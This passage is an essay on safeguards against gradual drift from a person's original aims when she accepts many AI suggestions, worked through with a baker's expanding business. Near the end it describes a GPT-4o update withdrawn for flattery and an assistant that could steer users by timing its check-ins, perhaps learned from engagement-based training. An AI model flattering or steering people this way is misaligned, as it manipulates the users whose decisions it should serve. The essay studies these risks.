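The developer whose plug-in grew into a much larger project stopped only because he happened to ask another AI system for a sanity check. An assistant could run such checks routinely, so that people who have no doubts would get them too. It could also change how it offers suggestions. Much of the evidence for these safeguards comes from other settings, such as coursework deadlines and handgun sales, and several of the safeguards are only proposals.

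| Safeguard | Route it mainly addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the starting aims | Unnoticed difference | Proposal; related tests on AI models only |
| Whole-distance check | Unnoticed difference, cyclic preference | Proposal |
| Limits fixed in advance | Changed standard | Tested on people, for deadlines and smoking |
| Budget for drift | Changed standard, unnoticed difference | Proposal; related test on simulated users |
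| Several options, including stopping or going back | Lost alternatives | Proposal; correlational data from organizations |
| Warnings about steps that are hard to undo | Lost alternatives | Proposal |
| Version history | Cyclic preference | Proposal |
| Fewer and larger approvals | Unnoticed difference | Proposal; records of real use, no experiment |
| Pauses | Changed standard, if the change is brief | Tested on people, with mixed results |
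| Considering the opposite | Unnoticed difference | Tested on people, for single judgements |
| Reviewer who compares first and latest versions | Unnoticed difference | Proposal; related test on AI judges |

### A record of the starting aims

Suppose the assistant begins by asking the baker what she wants, what she would be sorry to lose and what she would refuse. She answers that she wants a shop on her street with a bench where neighbours sit, wants to bake the bread herself, and doesn't want to owe anyone money. The assistant saves her answer with the date. She can add to it later but can't overwrite it.

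The words should be her own, because an assistant's summary could misstate her opinions and she might accept it. In the choice-blindness experiments, people often accepted false accounts of their own opinions. She should also write the words before the first suggestion, because people who had written with an assistant slanted toward one side recalled their earlier views as leaning toward that side.

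Assistants do not automatically give early statements this much weight. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which set out how the company wanted its models to behave, a user's later message overrode an earlier one that it contradicted. The document also said that ChatGPT shortened very long conversations, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts. Both rules work well when someone changes her mind about a font. But if the baker wrote "no debt" in her first week and asked for help with a loan application twenty months later, the second message would override the first, which the model might no longer see. OpenAI replaced that version in October 2026 with one that explains how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

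*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) tested how well models follow the same instructions when given them all at once or in pieces over a simulated conversation. Performance was 39 percent lower on average when the instructions came in pieces, and repeating them all at the end recovered part of the loss. That is a reason to bring the baker's record back into the conversation from time to time, though the tasks had right answers and no people took part.

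The record takes her perhaps ten minutes to write. It fails if she leaves out something she takes for granted. Asking what she would be sorry to lose might bring such things out, but that is a guess. Writing down an aim may also commit her to it, a concern that led Jakesch and colleagues to avoid asking people for their opinions in advance.

### The whole-distance check

The record makes it possible to ask the baker about the full move from her baseline as if it were one proposal. Before the $120,000 loan, the assistant could write:

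> On your first day you wrote that you wanted a shop with a bench where neighbours sit down, bread you baked yourself, and no debt. You now supply eight cafés, employ a baker and deliver to homes, and the next step is a $120,000 loan. Would you have said yes to all of this on the first day? Would you choose it today over the shop you described? If your answers differ, what have you learned since then?

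The first two questions are for her earlier and later selves. The third lets her say that the café rounds taught her something, and she learns more from an answer such as "I like running a team" than from a yes. She should answer before the assistant offers any opinion.

The assistant also needs a rule for when to ask. It could ask before any step that conflicts with the record or would be hard to undo, and otherwise after every five accepted suggestions. In the baker's case, it would first ask before step 5, because hiring a baker affects her wish to bake the bread herself. It would ask again before the loan, the weekend-only opening, the move to the industrial estate and the end of her own baking. These five checks over two years would take under an hour in total if each took ten minutes.

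The point she compares the present with also matters. In the numerical model of approved steps, the net value after $n$ steps is $n - n^2/10$. Suppose she checks after every third step and her standard never changes.

| Steps taken | Net value | Better than the start? | Better than at the last check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 2.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| 12 | −2.4 | No | No |

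If she compares the present only with the start, she sees no problem until step 12. If she also compares it with the last check, she sees at step 9 that she was better off at step 6. If she can go back, she recovers a value of 2.4, close to the maximum of 2.5. A good check therefore compares the present with at least one intermediate version as well as the start.

This check mainly protects her against unnoticed differences. It would also expose a cyclic preference, because she would prefer the first option to the last, though she would still have to decide which of her judgements to take back. If her standard has changed, she can learn that from the check, but not which standard is right. The check doesn't protect her against losing alternatives, such as the café she never opened.

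Nobody appears to have tested this check on people over a long series of suggestions. The nearest evidence is that Allan Brooks got a sound answer from Gemini when he described his whole story at once, and that Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than single actions. Neither involved comparison with a written baseline. The check could also do harm by reopening settled decisions. For example, telling a baker who has just signed a lease and hired two people that she once wanted something else may only make her lose sleep.

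### Limits fixed in advance

A person can also decide at the start where she will stop. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Alexander recommends choosing a *Schelling point*, a somewhat arbitrary point that people treat as a natural dividing line. Midnight works for the man playing a computer game because it is a round number. If he doesn't think about stopping until 12:01, he will find it harder to hold himself to 12:10. Similarly, "no loans" is a better limit for the baker than "no loans over $20,000", because on the day she needs $25,000, it will look almost the same as $20,000.

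A limit changes the choice a person faces. Without one, the player at midnight would compare stopping now with stopping in ten minutes, and he would always choose the ten minutes. With a midnight limit, playing on means giving up his only credible limit and probably playing all night. The baker would likewise ask whether she wants this loan enough to give up having any rule about debt.

Someone whose standard has changed may no longer care about the rule, so Alexander suggests outside enforcement. Gandhi could hand his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth pill. The baker might tell her assistant not to help with any loan application until a week has passed and her sister has read the plan.

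Experiments on self-imposed deadlines suggest that people know they need limits but not where to put them. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch (2002) studied 99 professionals on a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one section, participants chose their own binding deadlines for three papers and lost marks for lateness. Most chose deadlines before the last day, although they had nothing to gain from them except discipline. The section's average grade was about three points lower than that of the other section, where the instructor had spaced the deadlines evenly. In a second study, 60 people proofread three texts. Those with evenly spaced deadlines caught the most errors, followed by those who set their own deadlines and then those with a single final deadline.

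This evidence is weaker than its reputation. A journal later retracted a different paper co-written by Ariely because it contained fabricated data. He denies fabricating the data. Alberto Bisin and Kyle Hyndman (2020) also found that students wanted to set themselves deadlines, but in their field experiment the deadlines did not raise the share of tasks completed.

A study of smokers in the Philippines comes closer to Gandhi's arrangement with his friend. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered some smokers an account where they could deposit money for six months, which they would lose if they then failed a urine test for nicotine. Only 11 percent signed up, but the pass rate among all smokers offered the account was about 3 percentage points higher than among those not offered it. If the whole difference came from the people who signed up, the account helped roughly one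 in four of them quit. A financial penalty can therefore help people keep to a limit, but most people won't accept one.

Smokers who want to quit already know that they will be tempted, but the baker had no such warning. She set her rule when she knew least about running a business, so it may lead her to turn down a loan that she would be right to take once she knows more. She could allow herself to change the rule, but only after a delay and with a written reason, so that the decision doesn't depend on her mood that week. Crossing a limit once doesn't always destroy it. Alexander notes that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years without going on to ban unpopular opinions in general, perhaps because the exception has become traditional and now serves as the new limit.

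### A budget for drift

A *budget for drift* limits the total distance from the baseline and lets the person decide how to use it. Kanwal and Tran's bounded-influence constraint does this for preferences, but an assistant can't measure a person's preferences precisely enough to apply it. It could instead measure proxies for the person's recorded aims. The baker might decide to make at least half of her sales at the counter, bake at least twenty hours a week, and take on no debt. Her counter sales would probably have fallen to half around step 6, when she took on six more cafés, well before the loan.

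The assistant should measure each distance from the start instead of adding up every movement. Otherwise, if a baker tried wholesale for a year and gave it up, both changes would count against her limit even though she ended where she began. When she reaches a limit, the assistant could run the whole-distance check and ask her whether to raise the limit or stop, instead of refusing to help.

The only related test penalised a recommender for shifting users' preferences, but the users were simulated, so nobody knows how real people would respond. A budget also protects only what is measured, and the value of having neighbours sit on the bench is hard to measure. The baker could meet all three targets and still replace the bench with a rack of parcels.

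### Options, exits and saved versions

When an assistant makes one suggestion at a time, the person decides only whether to accept it. At step 4, the baker's assistant could have offered four options: taking wholesale orders, adding a coffee machine and three tables, changing nothing, or selling the second oven. For each, it could have described where the business would probably be in two years. This is the most direct protection against lost alternatives, because the baker would have seen the café option while she could still choose it.

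Chip and Dan Heath's *Decisive* (2013) describes research by Paul Nutt on 168 decisions in organizations. Decisions about whether to do one thing failed 52 percent of the time in the long run, compared with 32 percent of those with at least two alternatives. The alternatives may not explain the difference, since managers who consider only one option may be short of time or already in trouble. Extra options also take longer to read, and an assistant can fill a list with weak ones to make its favourite look better. Always listing "stop here" and "go back" limits this a little, because the assistant doesn't choose those two.

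Some steps also need a clear warning that they are hard to undo. In 2025 OpenAI wanted its models to favour actions that are easy to reverse, and to make backups and try a dry run before irreversible steps. A model asked to delete old promotional emails, for example, could offer to archive them instead. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the current version of the spec lets users explicitly override the principle on side effects, which they could not do before.

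That guidance concerns the model's own actions, but an assistant could apply the same idea to a person's decisions by estimating how hard each one would be to reverse. It might tell the baker that she could undo the website in an afternoon and sell the van at a loss of a few thousand dollars, but that she would be repaying the loan for years. Steps that are easy to reverse one at a time can also be hard to reverse together. She could drop any one café with a month's notice, but once she relied on eight of them to pay a baker and a driver, she couldn't drop them all.

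Being able to reverse a choice may make people less happy with it. Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert (2002) had photography students keep one of two prints they had made. Students who could exchange their print over the next few days later liked it less than students whose choice was final. This is a drawback for someone choosing a picture for her wall, but the same effect could benefit the baker. People who can't go back have more reason to talk themselves into liking what they chose, which makes their approval less informative.

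Saved versions of a document or program make it easier to go back. They can also show when someone has returned to an earlier choice. If the baker's new menu is nearly the same as one from March, the assistant can show her both and list the printing she paid for in between. Tversky's subjects usually called their circular choices a mistake once he pointed them out, so a reminder may be enough. But a version history can't bring back a lease or a dismissed employee, and even with a document it helps only if someone opens the old file.

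### Fewer approvals

Asking for approval more often can make people consider each request less carefully. OpenAI warned that asking people to confirm trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests." The paid testers' behavior fits that concern, since they refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on. Instead of frequent requests, OpenAI proposed agreeing in advance on what the assistant may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. Each agreement would expire after a set time.

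The baker could approve a six-month plan in the same way. She would see the part-time baker, the six cafés and the van together, along with the eight cafés and early deliveries they would bring, instead of considering each step separately. This protects against unnoticed differences because she can see their sum. The trolley experiments suggest that seeing where the series leads may also make her stricter about its first step, though no one has tested this with plans.

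A person may accept a bad item in a bundle because it comes with four good ones, as legislators do with large bills. The assistant should therefore present the plan as a whole but let her strike out any part. If she removes the van, it should tell her which other parts no longer make sense.

### Pauses and arguments against

Some changes in a person's standard wear off with time, like that of the player who regrets his late night at sunrise, and a pause allows for this. In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) propose a minimum delay and at least one independent check before high-stakes decisions. They also suggest that people watch for signs of narrowing in their own conversations. For example, someone who keeps rephrasing the same request could take this as a cue to stop and ask for alternatives.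 They present these as ideas for research, not tested methods.

The evidence for pauses is stronger when the delay comes before a commitment than when it comes after. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin (2017) compared American states before and after changes in their handgun sales laws, and found that waiting periods were associated with about 17 percent fewer gun homicides. By contrast, American consumers have three business days to cancel many sales made at their homes, but when the law professor Jeff Sovern (2014) surveyed businesses covered by such rules, he found that customers seldom used them. Some of those customers were surely happy with what they had bought. But cancelling also takes effort and means admitting a mistake, whereas a person who has to wait before buying can change her mind by doing nothing. So the baker should have her week before she signs the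 loan.

Shorter delays have been less reliable. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested *cognitive forcing*, designing a system so that people must think before they accept its advice. Their 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some had to answer first, some had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the system simply showed its advice with an explanation, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that chose designs by user ratings would tend to remove the most effective ones. A short enforced pause, with instructions to reflect, did not make philosophers less sensitive to the order in which they saw cases.

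What people think about during the pause may matter more than its length. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) showed people evidence for and against the death penalty. Telling them to be unbiased made no difference, but they judged the evidence more evenly when they asked themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer (2000) tested a similar method on 60 car experts. They mentioned either a high or a low price for a used car before asking what it was worth. The two groups' estimates differed by about 1,000 German marks, but by only about 350 when the experts first had to think of reasons the price they had heard might be wrong.

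Asking the baker what would make the van a mistake is less risky than asking why she wants it, because giving her reasons for wanting it could make her want it more. But the assistant should not ask for too many reasons. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) found that asking people for ten reasons why an event might have turned out differently made the actual outcome seem more inevitable, apparently because the reasons were hard to find. Asking for two reasons did not have this effect.

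These experiments all concern single judgements, and waiting can mean losing an opportunity. The used oven in step 1 was cheap, and someone else might have bought it if the baker had waited a week. The delay should therefore be longer for steps that are harder to undo. It will not help if the baker's standard has changed permanently, because she will want the loan just as much after the wait.

### A reviewer who has not followed the steps

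Someone who has approved every step finds it hard to see the result afresh. An assistant could therefore show the baker's first record and her latest plan to a reviewer who has seen nothing in between, and ask what has changed. The reviewer might be her sister, an accountant or another AI model. Because the reviewer hasn't followed the reasons for each step, they won't have gradually come to see the loss of the bench as normal.

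The reviewer needs a checklist. In Kaliutau's test, a checklist made AI judges much better at rejecting rewrites that had changed a passage's meaning. The baker's checklist could come from her record, with one item each for the bench, her own baking and debt. The reviewer should first list the differences without knowing her reasons, then read the reasons and say which differences they explain. Leaving out the second step would be unfair to her, because a reviewer who doesn't know about the café rounds may see a change as a loss when it came from something she learned.

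A second AI model is cheap and always available, but it may share the first one's tendencies, as the reporters' test with excerpts from Brooks's conversation showed. The baker's sister is more independent, but she has limited time and her own views about debt, and the baker may not want her to read two years of private plans.

### What developers ask of their models

Two leading developers have published what they want their models to do in situations like this. Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, says Claude should consider a person's deeper goals and long-term wellbeing as well as her immediate request. For example, if a programmer asks for help with one bug, Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. In the baker's case, this would mean mentioning the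 bench without redesigning the business around it. The constitution also says that if someone chooses a risky personal venture, Claude may express concern but should respect that the decision is hers.

They describe acceptable forms of reliance as "those that a person would endorse on reflection." An assistant can write a program for a user who doesn't want to learn programming, but this may not be acceptable if she has said she wants to improve her own skills.

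OpenAI's current *Model Spec*, dated October 29, 2026, lists human agency among its five values. According to Newsroom America, the company says this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes, a model should consider how users might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. They might see, for example, that a choice that seems harder in the moment "better serves their deeper commitments". The model can help them reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

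Both companies want models to raise a person's long-term aims and leave the decision to her. That would permit a check at step 9 of how far the whole plan has moved from where she started. But these passages leave the timing to the model's judgement, and Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. It is easier to judge when to raise those aims over an angry email that the user will regret tomorrow than over a delivery firm that the baker may come to love.

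The words "on reflection" leave open whose reflection counts. After step 12, the baker may think carefully about how much she relied on her assistant and endorse all of it. If her standard changed along the way, her endorsement is self-ratification and proves little. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote significant parts of the constitution, called self-ratification "too cheap" in 2021, so he knew the problem well.

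The constitution doesn't rely on endorsement alone. Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and never to create a false impression through selective emphasis. This rules out brainwashing and daily praise of the vans. It may not rule out the twelve suggestions made to the baker, since each came with a true and relevant reason. An assistant could make the standard stricter by asking the baker about her reliance early, while she still judges by her original aims, and again later. It should also give more weight to regret than to approval.

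Publishing a standard for a model's behaviour doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their developers' published specifications, reports that significant gaps remain. It mentions an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that OpenAI soon withdrew because the model had become too flattering. Anthropic also states that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. Laban's test of long conversations measured whether models completed tasks correctly, not whether they noticed that a person had moved away from her aims. To measure that, a developer could run simulated projects like the bakery, with the aims stated on the first day, and record whether the model mentioned them before the loan.

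### Objections

**Paternalism.** The baker is an adult spending her own money, and she may resent a program that asks whether she really wants her own business. Askell and Carlsmith share this concern and say Claude should avoid preachy or condescending replies. Showing her only her own words and leaving the decision to her is a good but incomplete answer, because someone still has to choose which words to show. She could choose them herself on the first day and decide then whether she wants checks at all. If she can switch the checks off at any moment, they won't protect her if her standards change, but if she can't, the assistant has taken over part of the decision. Letting her switch them off with a week's delay after she asks seems a fair compromise for a person's own business.

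**Interruption.** People use assistants to save time, and Anthropic counts needless check-ins on simple tasks as a fault. Five short checks over a two-year project are hardly a burden, but the same rule would be excessive for a shopping list. The number of false alarms matters more than the time the checks take. If the assistant questions every change to the opening hours, the baker will soon ignore it when it questions the loan. This is a reason to set a high threshold for interrupting, even though the assistant will then miss some cases.

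An assistant that keeps quoting a person's first aims may also hold her to that baseline when she has good reason to change, which would have been bad for Rhonda while she was in the cult. During the check, the assistant can reduce this risk by asking what she has learned and letting her add a new entry to the record without erasing the old one. It could also use the check with someone who keeps refusing to change. For example, it might ask a baker who has turned down every suggestion for two years whether she still wants the shop she described or has just stopped looking. Some bias towards the baseline will remain, because asking a person about an old aim suggests that she needs an excuse to abandon it.

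Checks can become as automatic as the approvals they are meant to correct. Someone who has clicked "Yes, I still want this" four times will probably click it a fifth time. The assistant can make automatic answers less likely by asking rarely and by requesting a sentence in the person's own words. But people can also write that sentence without thinking, and the assistant could even offer to draft it for them. A developer could measure how quickly attention fades by occasionally including a small error in the summary of a person's aims, with their prior consent, and seeing whether they correct it.

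Finally, an assistant could **steer a person by choosing when to check**. In the numerical model, a person asked to compare her position with the start would sincerely approve after six steps, be indifferent after ten and object after twelve. An assistant that asked only after the sixth step would get her sincere approval for a path that later turned bad. It could also ask on the day a large order came in, or ask about income before asking about the bench. An assistant could do this without intending to. If developers trained it on how long people keep using it, it could learn to check when people are most likely to carry on.

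A rule fixed before the first suggestion removes most of this freedom, especially if the baker can see the rule and a log records every check the assistant made or skipped. Some is left, because the assistant still judges which steps conflict with her record. Developers could measure the remaining freedom by randomly varying the timing of checks among consenting users with similar projects. If people who got their checks a week earlier ended up with very different businesses, the timing would be affecting the outcome.
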